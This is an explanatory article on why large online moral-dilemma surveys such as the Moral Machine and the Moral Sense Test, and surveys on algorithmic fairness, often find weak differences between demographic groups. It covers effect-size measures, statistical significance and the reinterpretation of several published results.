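# Why large-scale moral preference surveys often find weak group differences

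## What do these surveys measure, and when is a group difference weak?

In a moral preference survey, people judge what a person or machine should do in a situation the researchers describe. The largest surveys run on public websites and collect millions of answers. Researchers then compare groups defined by traits such as sex, age, religiosity and income, and often report that the differences are small. How much this finding tells us depends on how the researchers turned choices into numbers and what size of difference they consider small.

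The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and partner universities opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reproduces one of its dilemmas, with two drawings side by side under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" The car's brakes have failed, and if it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it will kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. In each dilemma, visitors clicked on the outcome they found preferable. The choice was forced because the page had no button for tossing a coin or declining to judge.

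AI developers have a practical interest in such answers. Awad and colleagues argue that people will not buy driverless cars, or tolerate them on the roads, if they object to the cars' ethical rules. Researchers also use the same kind of statistic to compare language models' moral judgments with people's, as in *MoCa* (2023).

### From clicks to a preference

One click reveals very little about the visitor's reasons. Suppose the visitor keeps the car on course, which spares a child and the passengers, harms pedestrians who broke the law, and avoids any intervention. Any of these could have been the reason.

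The designers randomised the dilemmas to separate the possible reasons for a choice. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and a program drew the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities, two for each of six contrasts: gender, age, fitness, social status, humans against pets, and larger groups against smaller ones. For each of these 12, the program also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was in the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Over enough dilemmas, the younger group is in the car, or in its path, as often as the older group is. If respondents still spare the younger group more often, its age must be the reason.

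These surveys summarise people's choices with the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which is the change in the probability that people choose an option when one of its features changes, averaged over all the other features. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) proposed it for experiments where people choose between options that differ in several features at once. In the paper's election example, the effect of a candidate being rich rather than poor is the chance that a rich candidate beats a particular opponent, minus the chance that an otherwise identical poor candidate beats the same opponent. The AMCE is the weighted average of this difference across all combinations of candidate and opponent.

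In a hypothetical survey, 200 dilemmas set younger people against older ones. In 100 of them there is one person on each side, and respondents spare the younger person 70 times and the older person 30 times, a difference of 40 percentage points. In the other 100 there are five people on each side, and respondents spare the younger group 80 times and the older group 20 times, a difference of 60 points. The AMCE of being young is (0.40 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.50. If three quarters of the dilemmas had involved groups of five, respondents with the same opinions would have produced an AMCE of 0.55. The AMCE therefore depends on both the respondents and the mix of scenarios, and Hainmueller and colleagues point out that the analyst is free to choose the mix.

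In the real data, the AMCE for age was 0.49. Every dilemma behind it put a younger group against an older one, so the two probabilities add up to one, and 0.49 means that respondents spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. The same opinions would have produced a smaller AMCE if the survey had also paired groups of the same age, because respondents choosing between two young groups spare a young group half the time whatever they think about age. Awad and colleagues expected that giving such pairs equal weight would halve the AMCE for age.

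A difference between groups is twice as large in AMCEs as in percentages of choices. If women spare the younger group in 76% of dilemmas and men in 74%, the AMCEs are 0.52 and 0.48, so a two-point gap in choices becomes a four-point gap in AMCEs. A reader comparing surveys has to know which measure each one reports.

### One difference on three scales

A group difference is a difference in average answers between demographic groups, and its size is called the effect size. Researchers commonly use three scales to measure it. If 55% of women and 45% of men would spare the younger group in a dilemma, the difference is 10 percentage points.

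In percentage points the difference is 10.

The standardised difference, d, is the gap divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their group's average. If we code "spare the younger" as 1 and "spare the older" as 0, the standard deviation within a group is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion who answer 1. Here the standard deviation is just under 0.5 for both sexes, so d = 0.10 / 0.4975, or about 0.20.

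The share of variance explained is the fraction of the total variation in answers that group membership accounts for. *Meaningful Associations Redux* gives the usual benchmarks and the formula for converting d into a correlation when two groups are equal in size, r = d / √(d² + 4). Here r is 0.10, and squaring it gives 0.01, so gender explains 1% of the variation in answers.

In this example, most women want one outcome and most men want the other. Anyone who reads only the last figure will still conclude that gender is irrelevant, and the benchmarks of the psychologist Jacob Cohen, under which an r of 0.1 is "small", encourage that reading. If the percentages were 80 and 70 instead, the gap would still be 10 points, d would rise slightly to 0.23 and the share of variance to 1.3%, but the two majorities would agree. Readers need the percentages themselves to see whether the majorities disagree,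 because none of the three scales shows this.

The share of variance also depends on how many people each group contributes. *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d* treats this dependence in detail. If the 55% and the 45% stay the same but women make up only a tenth of the respondents, gender explains about 0.4% of the variation instead of 1%. The reduction is larger for smaller minorities. If 90% of a minority chose an option while everyone else split evenly, the gap would be 40 points, but if that minority made up 2% of respondents, membership of it would explain little more than 1% of the variation.

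### Significant, large, undetected, negligible

Researchers call a difference between groups statistically significant when a gap at least as large as the one they observed would be improbable if the groups did not really differ. By convention, that probability, called the p-value, must be below 5%. The p-value does not directly measure the size of the difference. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which gives the American Statistical Association's position, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warn that a large enough sample can make even a tiny effect significant, and that a large effect may not reach significance in a small sample.

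The reason is the standard error, the typical amount by which an estimate misses the true value because of chance in who answered. It shrinks with the square root of the number of people. With 500,000 women and 500,000 men giving one answer each, the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.1 percentage points. Suppose 50.25% of the women and 49.75% of the men choose an option. That half-point gap is five standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than once in a million surveys. The gap is highly statistically significant, but gender explains only 0.0025% of the variation in answers. Suppose instead that a survey of 100 people finds that 33 of 60 women and 18 of 40 men choose the option. The gap is now 10 points, twenty times as large, but the standard error is also about 10 points, so the gap is not statistically significant.

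(The first calculation needs a million people, not merely a million answers. One person's 13 answers tend to resemble one another and carry less information than 13 strangers' would, which is why Awad and colleagues adjusted their standard errors for repeated answers by the same respondent.)

A null result, in which a test detects no difference, does not prove equality, though researchers have long been tempted to read it that way. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a clinical trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The trial enrolled 100 patients, though a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their data were consistent with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

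A better guide is the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that are plausible given the data. Four invented surveys illustrate how to use it to classify group differences. In each, the researchers decided beforehand that a difference of less than two points in either direction would be too small to matter.

| Respondents | Observed difference (points) | 95% confidence interval | Detected? | Under two points? |
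|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | yes | yes |
| 10,000 | 10 | 8 to 12 | yes | no |
| 40,000 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | no | yes |
| 100 | 10 | −10 to 30 | no | cannot tell |

The survey of a million people found a real but negligible difference. The survey of 40,000 did not detect a difference, but it showed that any difference is negligible. The survey of a hundred also detected none, but it supports no conclusion about size, because women might be 30 points more inclined to the option than men, or 10 points less. An author could report "no significant difference" for both of the smaller surveys.

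None of the four cases shows that the difference is absent. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that standard tests cannot establish that a difference is exactly zero; they can at most show that it lies below some limit. Researchers do this with an equivalence test, and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises them to set the limit based on the smallest effect they would care about. No formula supplies that limit. A two-point difference may not matter to a psychologist but may matter a good deal to someone writing a rule for millions of people, so calling a difference weak is partly a judgment about what is at stake.

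### Groups, individuals and countries

Even a negligible group difference doesn't show how far people agree, because a comparison of averages can't distinguish a consensus from an even split within every group. In the earlier example of 55% of women and 45% of men, two randomly chosen women would disagree 49.5% of the time, and a randomly chosen woman and man would disagree 50.5% of the time. Nearly all the disagreement is within-group variation, meaning disagreement among members of the same group. The group difference would have been zero if both groups had split 50 to 50, which is as divided as respondents can be on a yes-or-no question. It would also have been zero if 97% of each group had given the same answer.

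The AMCE also obscures individual preferences because it averages how strongly people lean as well as which way. Suppose 60% of respondents slightly favour the old, sparing the younger group in 45% of dilemmas, while the other 40% spare it in 90%. The younger group then survives in 63% of dilemmas overall, which gives an AMCE of 0.26 in favour of youth even though most respondents favour the old. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) likewise warns, about its own estimates, that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference.

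Opposed preferences can also cancel out in an average. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) discusses an American experiment on which immigrants to admit. The applicant's country of origin seemed to matter little on average, but respondents high in ethnocentrism appeared to favour some countries over others in a way that those low in ethnocentrism did not. A breakdown by age or income might have missed this difference, since it depended on an attitude.

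A survey can find weak differences between demographic groups but large ones between countries. For example, women and men might answer alike within every country while the countries differ from each other by 20 points. The Moral Machine located visitors by their IP addresses, so Awad and colleagues could compare 130 countries as well as the demographic groups among the 492,921 people who had filled in an optional questionnaire.

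The comparisons also use different scales. For countries, Awad and colleagues converted each AMCE into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between a country and the average country. That standard deviation measures the spread among national averages, which is usually far narrower than the spread among people. If the average country has an AMCE of 0.50 for sparing the young, and the standard deviation across countries is 0.05, a country at 0.60 has a z-score of 2, which sounds extreme. Its respondents spare the younger group in 80% of dilemmas, compared with 75% in the average country. Relative to the spread of individual answers, that gap is a d of about 0.12. The same five-point difference between men and women would probably be called a weak effect.

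## What did the largest moral dilemma surveys find about demographic groups?

The largest body of evidence comes from the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare, made by about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories, and measured nine preferences. On average, visitors preferred to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, the young over the old, people crossing legally over jaywalkers, people of higher status over those of lower status, the fit over the overweight, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. They also preferred the car to stay on course. The first three preferences were the strongest. The preference for staying on course was the weakest, with an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.06, so visitors chose it in about 53% of dilemmas.

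All of the study's findings about demographic groups come from the 492,921 visitors who filled in the optional questionnaire on age, gender, education, income, politics and religion.

For each of the nine preferences, Awad and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with several traits at once. The outcome was 1 if the respondent chose the generally preferred option, such as sparing the women, and 0 otherwise. Including all six traits together mattered because they overlap. Women in the sample tended to be younger than men, so simply comparing the sexes might have picked up an age difference. Gender and college education were yes-or-no variables. Age, income, political views and religiosity were standardised, so each of their coefficients gives the change in the outcome per standard deviation of that trait.

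All the coefficients were below 0.1, and the authors concluded that none of the traits had a sizeable effect. The two most notable, they wrote, were gender and religiosity. In the published article, male respondents are "0.06% less inclined to spare females", which taken literally is a difference of six choices in every ten thousand. Each standard deviation increase in religiosity is associated with 0.09% more inclination to spare humans over pets.

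### A mistaken unit

The percent signs are almost certainly wrong. When the outcome is 0 or 1, a coefficient of 0.06 is a change of 0.06 in probability, or six percentage points. The same article reports the preference for the young on this scale, as 0.49. In an earlier manuscript hosted by the University of Exeter, Awad and colleagues put the gender difference at "0.06 percentage point" and the religious one at "0.09 more inclination", with no unit. Both became percentages in the journal version.

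The sample size also suggests that the gap between men and women was larger than 0.06 percentage points. Each respondent saw two gender dilemmas per session, for a total of roughly a million choices, and about 70% of the respondents were men. The standard error of the gap is therefore at least 0.11 percentage points. A true gap of 0.06 points would have been too small to distinguish from noise, and nobody would have reported it as one of the study's two most notable results.

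Six percentage points is still a modest difference. If women spared the female characters in 60% of dilemmas and men in 54%, the standardised difference would be about 0.12, and in a sample with this many men, gender would explain about 0.3% of the variation in answers. But the AMCEs would be 0.20 for women and 0.08 for men, so the women's preference would be more than twice as strong.

The religious difference is larger than it looks, because 0.09 is the change for one standard deviation of religiosity. Someone one standard deviation above average would spare the humans about 18 percentage points more often than someone one standard deviation below. Coefficients below 0.1 therefore still allow gaps of nearly 20 points between fairly religious and fairly irreligious people, or between fairly old and fairly young people. It is debatable whether gaps that large count as "no sizable impact."

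In a manuscript in MIT's repository, Awad and colleagues report several more coefficients, including that men were 0.09 more inclined than women to spare humans, and that each standard deviation increase in religiosity went with 0.08 less inclination to spare people crossing legally. These coefficients are not in the published text, so they deserve less weight. Awad and colleagues also acknowledge a further uncertainty in the religious and political results. Visitors always judged the dilemmas before answering the questionnaire, and making thirteen life-and-death decisions might influence how people describe their politics or faith, though it is less likely to change the age they report.

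### Same direction, different strength

Awad and colleagues put more weight on a second analysis. For each trait, they compared two contrasting groups, such as the oldest and youngest quarters of respondents, or people earning under $10,000 a year and people earning over $80,000. All nine preferences ran in the same direction in all twelve groups. For example, men and women both favoured sparing women, though women did so more strongly. The researchers concluded that individual variations are theoretically important but "not essential information for policymakers".

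The absence of reversals is stronger evidence of agreement for some preferences than for others. Visitors chose to keep the car on course in only 53% of dilemmas, so a group that differed from the average by a little over three points in the other direction would have reversed the preference. None did, even though the comparison left out the middle of the range for most traits, which made differences more likely to appear. For age, visitors spared the younger side about 75% of the time, so a group could have been 20 points less favourable to the young and still have preferred to spare them. The analysis also compared groups on one trait at a time, so it cannot rule out a reversal among, say, young religious men.

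A regulator can learn from these results whether most men and most women lean the same way, but also needs the sizes of the gaps to know how many people would object to a rule and who they are.

### The contrast with countries

The article treats differences between countries as far more important. The authors described each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by its nine standardised AMCEs, then used an algorithm that starts with separate countries and merges the most similar ones step by step. This produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The clusters do not match geography exactly. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* (2018) notes that Czechs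 answered like Latin Americans and Sri Lankans like western Europeans.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were both weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Respondents in Southern countries also favoured women and fit people unusually strongly, and had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets than those in the other clusters. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and people who obeyed the law each varied little across the three clusters.

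These differences correlate with other facts about the countries. Awad and colleagues measured how far each country's answers were from those of the United States, and compared this with its cultural distance from the United States in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. Across 72 countries the rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Respondents in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group and for saving the young. Those in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers. Where incomes were more unequal, respondents distinguished more between people of high and low status, and where women's health and survival were better, they favoured women more. The correlations were all between about 0.3 and 0.5. Awad and colleagues warn that the split between individualistic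 and collectivistic cultures could be an important obstacle to a universal machine ethics.

Averaging removes most individual disagreement, so even small differences between national averages can correlate strongly with wealth or culture. Correlations like these therefore do not show that countries differ greatly. The scale on the plot of national age preferences runs from about 0.4 to 0.6, and countries near opposite ends of it would spare the young in roughly 70% and 80% of dilemmas. That ten-point gap is not much larger than the six-point gap between men and women over sparing women, and smaller than the 18-point gap that the religiosity coefficient implies for sparing humans.

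The authors set demographic differences aside because groups agreed on the direction of the preferences, and countries nearly agree on direction too. Azim Shariff, one of the authors, told Scientific American that there was no country where people on average preferred the old to the young, or action to inaction. The article also reports a preference for sparing women in nearly all countries. If agreement on direction makes differences between men and women inessential, it should do much the same for differences between Brazil and Japan. Governments write traffic law for countries and not for age groups, which is a practical reason to treat countries separately, but that reason does not come from the effect sizes.

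### The Moral Sense Test

An older web project, the Moral Sense Test, also reported weak demographic differences. Volunteers on this Harvard website judged short stories about harm. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) used answers that about 5,000 visitors gave between September 2003 and January 2004. The visitors came from 120 countries, though mostly English-speaking ones.

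Four of the stories involved a runaway train about to kill five people. Denise can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead, and 89% of respondents judged this permissible. Frank can save the five only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into the train's path, and 11% judged that permissible. Because Frank has to touch his victim and Denise does not, the researchers added two stories in which the characters, Ned and Oscar, both throw a switch. Hitting one person is the means of saving the five in Ned's story, which 56% judged permissible, but only a foreseen side effect in Oscar's, which 72% judged permissible. The 16-point gap fits the principle of double effect, under which harming someone as a side effect of doing good can be permissible when harming them as a means to it is not.

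The researchers then asked whether each demographic group drew the same distinctions. They found little variation by gender, age, education, ethnicity, religion or nationality, within the limited range of their sample. Their test was whether members of a group judged Denise's act more permissible than Frank's, and Oscar's more permissible than Ned's. A group in which 89% approve of Denise's act and 11% approve of Frank's would pass. So would a group in which 60% approve of Denise's and 30% approve of Frank's, even though the two groups differ by 29 percentage points on Denise and 19 on Frank. The result therefore shows that the groups ranked the acts in each pair the same way, but not that they gave the same answers.

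Hauser and colleagues only tested groups large enough to give a reliable result. Judgments of Denise and Frank differ so much that 22 people were enough. Judgments of Ned and Oscar differ much less, and by the usual power calculation, testing that difference takes several hundred people, so they left the smaller minorities out of that comparison.

Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016) report in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* that age predicted 1.4% of the variance in the earlier study's judgments, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12.

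A later, much broader analysis of the Moral Sense Test covered 145 scenarios, some about morality and some about convention, and compared volunteers by gender, education, politics and religion. Each factor sometimes produced a statistically significant difference in the direction earlier research would predict, but the effect sizes were extremely small. The researchers concluded that these factors are relatively unimportant for judgments of unfamiliar scenarios.

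Hauser and colleagues explain that they chose unfamiliar, artificial dilemmas over real controversies such as abortion, euthanasia and war so that respondents would have no personal attachment to the details. They also made the characters anonymous so that loyalty to one's own group would not affect the answers. These choices make sense for isolating a moral principle. But they also remove much of what might lead a Catholic and an atheist, or a conservative and a socialist, to answer differently, because churches and parties have taught their members a great deal about abortion but very little about dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger off a footbridge.

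(In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Marc Hauser, who led the project, had committed research misconduct in experiments with monkeys. The findings did not concern the Moral Sense Test.)

Some smaller studies have found no demographic differences. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* reports no association between demographic or cultural variables and moral judgments in three fairly large samples. The paper suggests that where men and women do differ in their judgments, the cause is a difference in emotional and empathic responses.

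### Three trolley problems in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode with three traditional trolley problems, and 70,000 people in 42 countries completed all three. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) compared the results in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. The three problems were Switch (Denise's dilemma), Footbridge (Frank's) and Loop. In Loop, the trolley can be diverted onto a track where one worker's body will stop it before it reaches the five, so his death saves them but nobody has to push him.

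In every country, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in Switch (81% on average across countries), less willing in Loop (72%), and least willing in Footbridge (51%). An earlier project had found that respondents in two of 19 countries slightly favoured Loop over Switch, but it typically had only about 39 respondents per scenario in those two countries. Neither exception appeared in the newer survey, which had at least 200 respondents in every country.

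Countries ranked Switch, Loop and Footbridge in the same order of approval, though their levels of approval differed. The gap between Switch and Loop varied less among countries with larger samples, which suggests that chance caused most of its variation. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among countries with large samples, which chance cannot easily explain. Awad and colleagues infer that culture strongly influences how people respond to Footbridge.

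They traced part of the variation to relational mobility, the ease with which people in a society can find new friends and partners. Other research has found that people distrust those who would sacrifice one person for five. That distrust does more harm to people who cannot easily replace their friends, so people in low-mobility societies have more reason to reject the sacrifice. Consistent with this account, acceptance of the sacrifice was higher where relational mobility was higher among the 23 countries with a measure of it. The correlations were 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge, and the link remained after controlling for individualism, wealth and religiosity.

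The choice of countries affects how large the differences look. Arutyunova and colleagues cite figures for the classic trolley problem in which 81% of Americans, 63% of Russians and 52% of Chinese respondents thought it permissible to kill one person to save five. Awad and colleagues argue that comparing the United States with China exaggerates the difference between East and West, because Americans are among the Western populations most willing to accept the sacrifice and the Chinese are among the Eastern populations least willing.

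Their figure of 51% for Footbridge is also far higher than the 11% who approved of Frank's push on the Moral Sense Test. The two websites attracted different visitors, and theirs asked what the man should do, while the Moral Sense Test asked whether pushing is permissible. There may also be a generational difference. The authors cite evidence that acceptance of such sacrifices has risen steadily for decades and is now about 45 to 60% among people born after 1990. If so, age matters more in this dilemma than the Moral Sense Test's 1.4% suggests.

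### Evidence that men and women differ

The clearest contrary evidence concerns gender, and some of it comes from the Moral Sense Test itself. Arutyunova and colleagues combined answers from 332 visitors to the test in the United States, Britain and Canada with answers from 327 Russians. Each person rated 30 scenarios in which someone sacrifices one life to save five, on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), and the researchers averaged the ratings. The groups drew much the same distinctions; for example, men and women in both samples judged harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. But men were more willing to accept the sacrifice than women, younger people more than older people, and the Western sample more than the Russian one.

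These effects are tiny by the paper's own figures, which give ω as 0.039 for gender, 0.045 for age and 0.048 for culture. The square of ω is the share of variance explained, so gender would explain less than 0.2% of the variation, but the paper's table of results implies something different.

The denominator of ω² should be the total variation of ratings around their average, which is 841 in the table. The published values can be reproduced only by dividing by 11,384, the sum of the squared ratings before subtracting the average. That number is large mainly because the average rating was about 4 rather than 0, not because people disagreed. With the correct denominator, gender explains about 2.1% of the variation, age 2.8% and culture 3.2%. The standardised difference between men and women is about 0.32, or a third of a point on the seven-point scale. This is still a small effect by the usual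 benchmarks, but the share of variance is about fourteen times the published figure.

It is also well above the 0.12 for gender in the Moral Machine, though the two figures measure different things. An average of 30 ratings is a less noisy measure of a person than one click, so group differences stand out more.

The paper also reports that Western men accepted the sacrifice more than Russian men did, while Western and Russian women did not differ. These results don't establish whether culture affects only men, because the direct test of whether the gender gap varied between the two cultures was not significant (p = 0.14).

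A single answer to a trolley problem can also hide what the respondent cares about. Someone who refuses to push one man to his death to save five may be following a rule against killing, may put little weight on the five deaths, or may prefer not to intervene. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on such dilemmas, discusses the CNI model, which separates these three tendencies by varying whether the action would do more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or demands it. The review reports that in two studies of American online workers, women were more sensitive than men to moral norms and more inclined towards inaction. The difference over norms also appeared among Chinese students and Japanese online workers, and it remained when the reviewers pooled the available data. The difference over inaction appeared among the Chinese students but not the Japanese workers, and men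 and women did not differ consistently in how much weight they gave to consequences.

These results help explain why earlier studies of gender disagreed. The size of the gap depends on which of the three tendencies a dilemma brings out. In Footbridge, following the norm and doing nothing lead to the same answer, so women's two tendencies reinforce each other. In a dilemma where the norm demands action, the two would favor opposite answers, and men and women might answer similarly for different reasons.

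Questionnaires about general values also show gender differences. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues present a new questionnaire for moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, the kind of society that most psychology has studied. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), women in this research placed more importance than men on equality and purity, and responses also differed notably by religion and political ideology. Rating the importance of purity is a different task from choosing whom a car should hit, so these gender differences are compatible with the near-tie in the dilemma surveys. But they show that the weak differences in those surveys cannot be generalised to all moral judgments.

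The table shows the largest group difference in each main study, with the corrected figures for the Moral Machine and for Arutyunova and colleagues.

| Study | Sample | Measure | Largest group difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, Moral Machine | 492,921 web volunteers who gave demographics | one choice between two outcomes | religiosity: about 9 points per standard deviation; gender: about 6 points |
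| Hauser and colleagues, Moral Sense Test | about 5,000 web volunteers | permissible or not, four dilemmas | age: 1.4% of variance |
| Moral Sense Test, later analysis | web volunteers | judgments of 145 scenarios | "extremely small" for gender, education, politics and religion |
| Awad and colleagues, trolley problems | 70,000 web volunteers, 42 countries | sacrifice one to save five, three dilemmas | between countries: acceptance correlates 0.56 to 0.67 with relational mobility |
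| Arutyunova and colleagues | 659 Russian and Western web volunteers | average of 30 ratings | culture: 3.2% of variance; age: 2.8%; gender: 2.1% |

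## Do judgments about fair algorithms and good AI answers follow the same pattern?

People are far more likely to have an algorithm screen their job application, or to ask a chatbot for advice, than to choose whom a runaway train should hit. Surveys about these systems are far smaller than the Moral Machine, often with only a few hundred respondents. In most of them, age, gender and education again predict little about respondents' answers. Political leaning and race sometimes predict much more, mainly when the question is whom an algorithm should favour.

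### Which facts may a bail algorithm use?

In the United States, a bail decision determines whether a defendant waits for trial in custody or at home. Some courts consult a program called COMPAS, which estimates the risk that the defendant will commit another crime. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans how fair it would be for such a program to use each of eight facts: the defendant's earlier offences, the description of the current charge, its severity, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours, age, gender and race. Respondents rated each fact from 1 to 7, where 7 meant that they strongly agreed it was fair to use. (The paper first appeared in 2020, but these results come from its final version, which uses a survey from December 2021.)

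The researchers estimated how the average rating across all eight facts varied with each respondent trait, holding the other traits constant. The confidence intervals are calculated from their standard errors.

| Respondent's trait | Change in rating (points) | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards "very conservative" on a five-point scale | 0.236 | 0.046 | 0.15 to 0.33 |
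| One age bracket older | 0.049 | 0.042 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| Male | 0.049 | 0.103 | −0.15 to 0.25 |
| White | −0.094 | 0.117 | −0.32 to 0.14 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.030 | 0.107 | −0.18 to 0.24 |

Only political leaning had a significant effect, which adds up to almost a full point between the very liberal and the very conservative. The interval for gender makes an average difference of over a quarter of a point unlikely. The result for age is less informative, because the data are still compatible with an increase of 0.13 points per bracket, which would add up to two thirds of a point between a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old.

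Liberals and conservatives ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order, with the current charge and the adult record near the top and race and gender near the bottom. As on the Moral Sense Test, people could agree on the ranking and still disagree about what was acceptable. For juvenile misdemeanours, each step toward the conservative end of the political scale added 0.405 points to the rating. Based on the published coefficients, a young non-white woman without a degree would rate this fact about 3.4 if she were very liberal and 5.0 if she were very conservative. The midpoint is 4, so the liberal would object to using it and the conservative would approve.

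An average over eight facts could also hide gender or racial differences about particular facts. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found two such differences. Men rated the use of race 0.27 points higher than other respondents (standard error 0.135), and white respondents rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.41 points lower than non-white respondents (0.204). However, comparing ratings of eight facts by age, gender, race and education takes 32 comparisons, and one or two would be significant by chance alone. The racial difference has slightly better support because an earlier study also found that people of colour considered some facts fairer to use.

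### An inconsistent record

That earlier study, by Albach and Wright, covered six kinds of decision, including bail, loans and hospital resources. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that only 21 of the 4,536 relationships the study tested were significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 227 on average, so Albach and Wright presumably used a much stricter one. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but makes small differences easier to miss.

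Other results depend on what the researchers asked. Araujo and colleagues found no link between age, gender or education and how fair people considered algorithmic decisions in health, the media and justice. But women in their survey rated such decisions as less useful, and older people rated them as less useful and riskier. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, concludes that younger, more educated and male respondents view algorithmic decisions and their fairness more positively. Araujo's results fit that conclusion for usefulness but not for fairness.

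*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviews 39 studies published by March 2021, with more than 25,000 observations. Their findings are hard to combine, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Some asked whether an algorithm's outcomes were fair, others whether it used acceptable information, and others whether its procedure was consistent or allowed appeals. A null result on one of these questions does not imply a null result on the others. The evidence also comes almost entirely from Western democracies. Twenty-three of the studies took place in the United States alone, so they could hardly have found differences between countries like those in the Moral Machine data.

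### Whom should an algorithm favour?

The choice of question matters even more in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025). In this experiment, 598 Americans read about a hiring algorithm and another 595 read about a bail algorithm. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned descriptions. The "fair" algorithm treated all demographic groups equally, the "affirmative" one favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination, and the "discriminatory" one favoured historically privileged groups. The fourth description did not mention the treatment of groups. Participants then rated the algorithm's fairness and objectivity, their trust in it and their support for it on seven-point scales.

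In hiring, liberals and conservatives gave the fair algorithm similar ratings. More liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more, and rated the discriminatory one lower. With each step towards the liberal end of a five-point scale, support for the affirmative algorithm relative to the discriminatory one rose by 0.55 points (standard error 0.14), or about 2.2 points across the whole scale.

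Political leaning had no detectable relationship with support when results were averaged over all four versions (p = 0.97), because the opposite trends cancelled out. Political leaning also made no detectable difference among participants who read nothing about how the algorithm treated groups. A survey about hiring algorithms in general would therefore have missed a large political disagreement.

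The clearest division in the bail study was racial. Non-white participants rated the affirmative algorithm between 0.79 and 1.06 points higher than white participants did, depending on the scale, with standard errors of just under 0.3. The standardised differences are roughly 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.12 for the Moral Machine's gender gap. Ratings of the other three versions showed no detectable racial difference. Because only one version in four divided the groups, the interaction between race and version explained just 2 or 3% of the variation in ratings, which would usually be considered a small effect.

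Lima and colleagues suggest that race mattered more in bail because it is so prominent in American debates about criminal justice, while debates about hiring also concern gender and other identities. The contrast between the two settings is less certain than this explanation implies. The affirmative algorithm's lead in support grew by 0.23 points per political step in bail and 0.55 in hiring, but the difference of 0.31 has a standard error of about 0.19 and could easily be due to chance. The racial gap in support for the affirmative algorithm was 0.94 points in bail and 0.49 in hiring, and chance could explain that difference too. The racial gap was clearly larger in bail only for trust and objectivity.

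The researchers did not detect a difference between versions in the effect of gender in either setting, and they concluded that gender did not influence views of the different algorithms. But men rated the fair hiring algorithm 0.57 to 0.79 points higher than other participants did, a standardised difference of 0.4 to 0.5. The gaps for the other three hiring algorithms were all below 0.3 points. Only about 150 people read each version, so the pattern may be due to chance, but the data do not show that men and women judged the algorithms alike.

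### Questions that affect the respondent's own group

A plausible explanation for these findings is that groups differ more when a question involves a current political dispute or their own interests. The surveys in *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (Pierson, 2017) allow a test of the role of self-interest, because one question directly concerned women's opportunities. It asked whether an education company's program should use gender when recommending courses to students, if doing so would make the recommendations more accurate but show women fewer science courses.

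Men were more willing than women to let an algorithm use gender in all four of Pierson's surveys, and the difference was significant each time. It ranged from 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, among 573 people who answered through Google Consumer Surveys, to 1.1 points, among 163 people who responded through social media and email lists. The other two surveys questioned the same 87 computer science students before and after a lecture, so there were three separate samples. On average, both men and women opposed using gender, women more strongly. In the Google sample, 41% of men and 29% of women answered 4 or above, a standardised difference of about 0.25.

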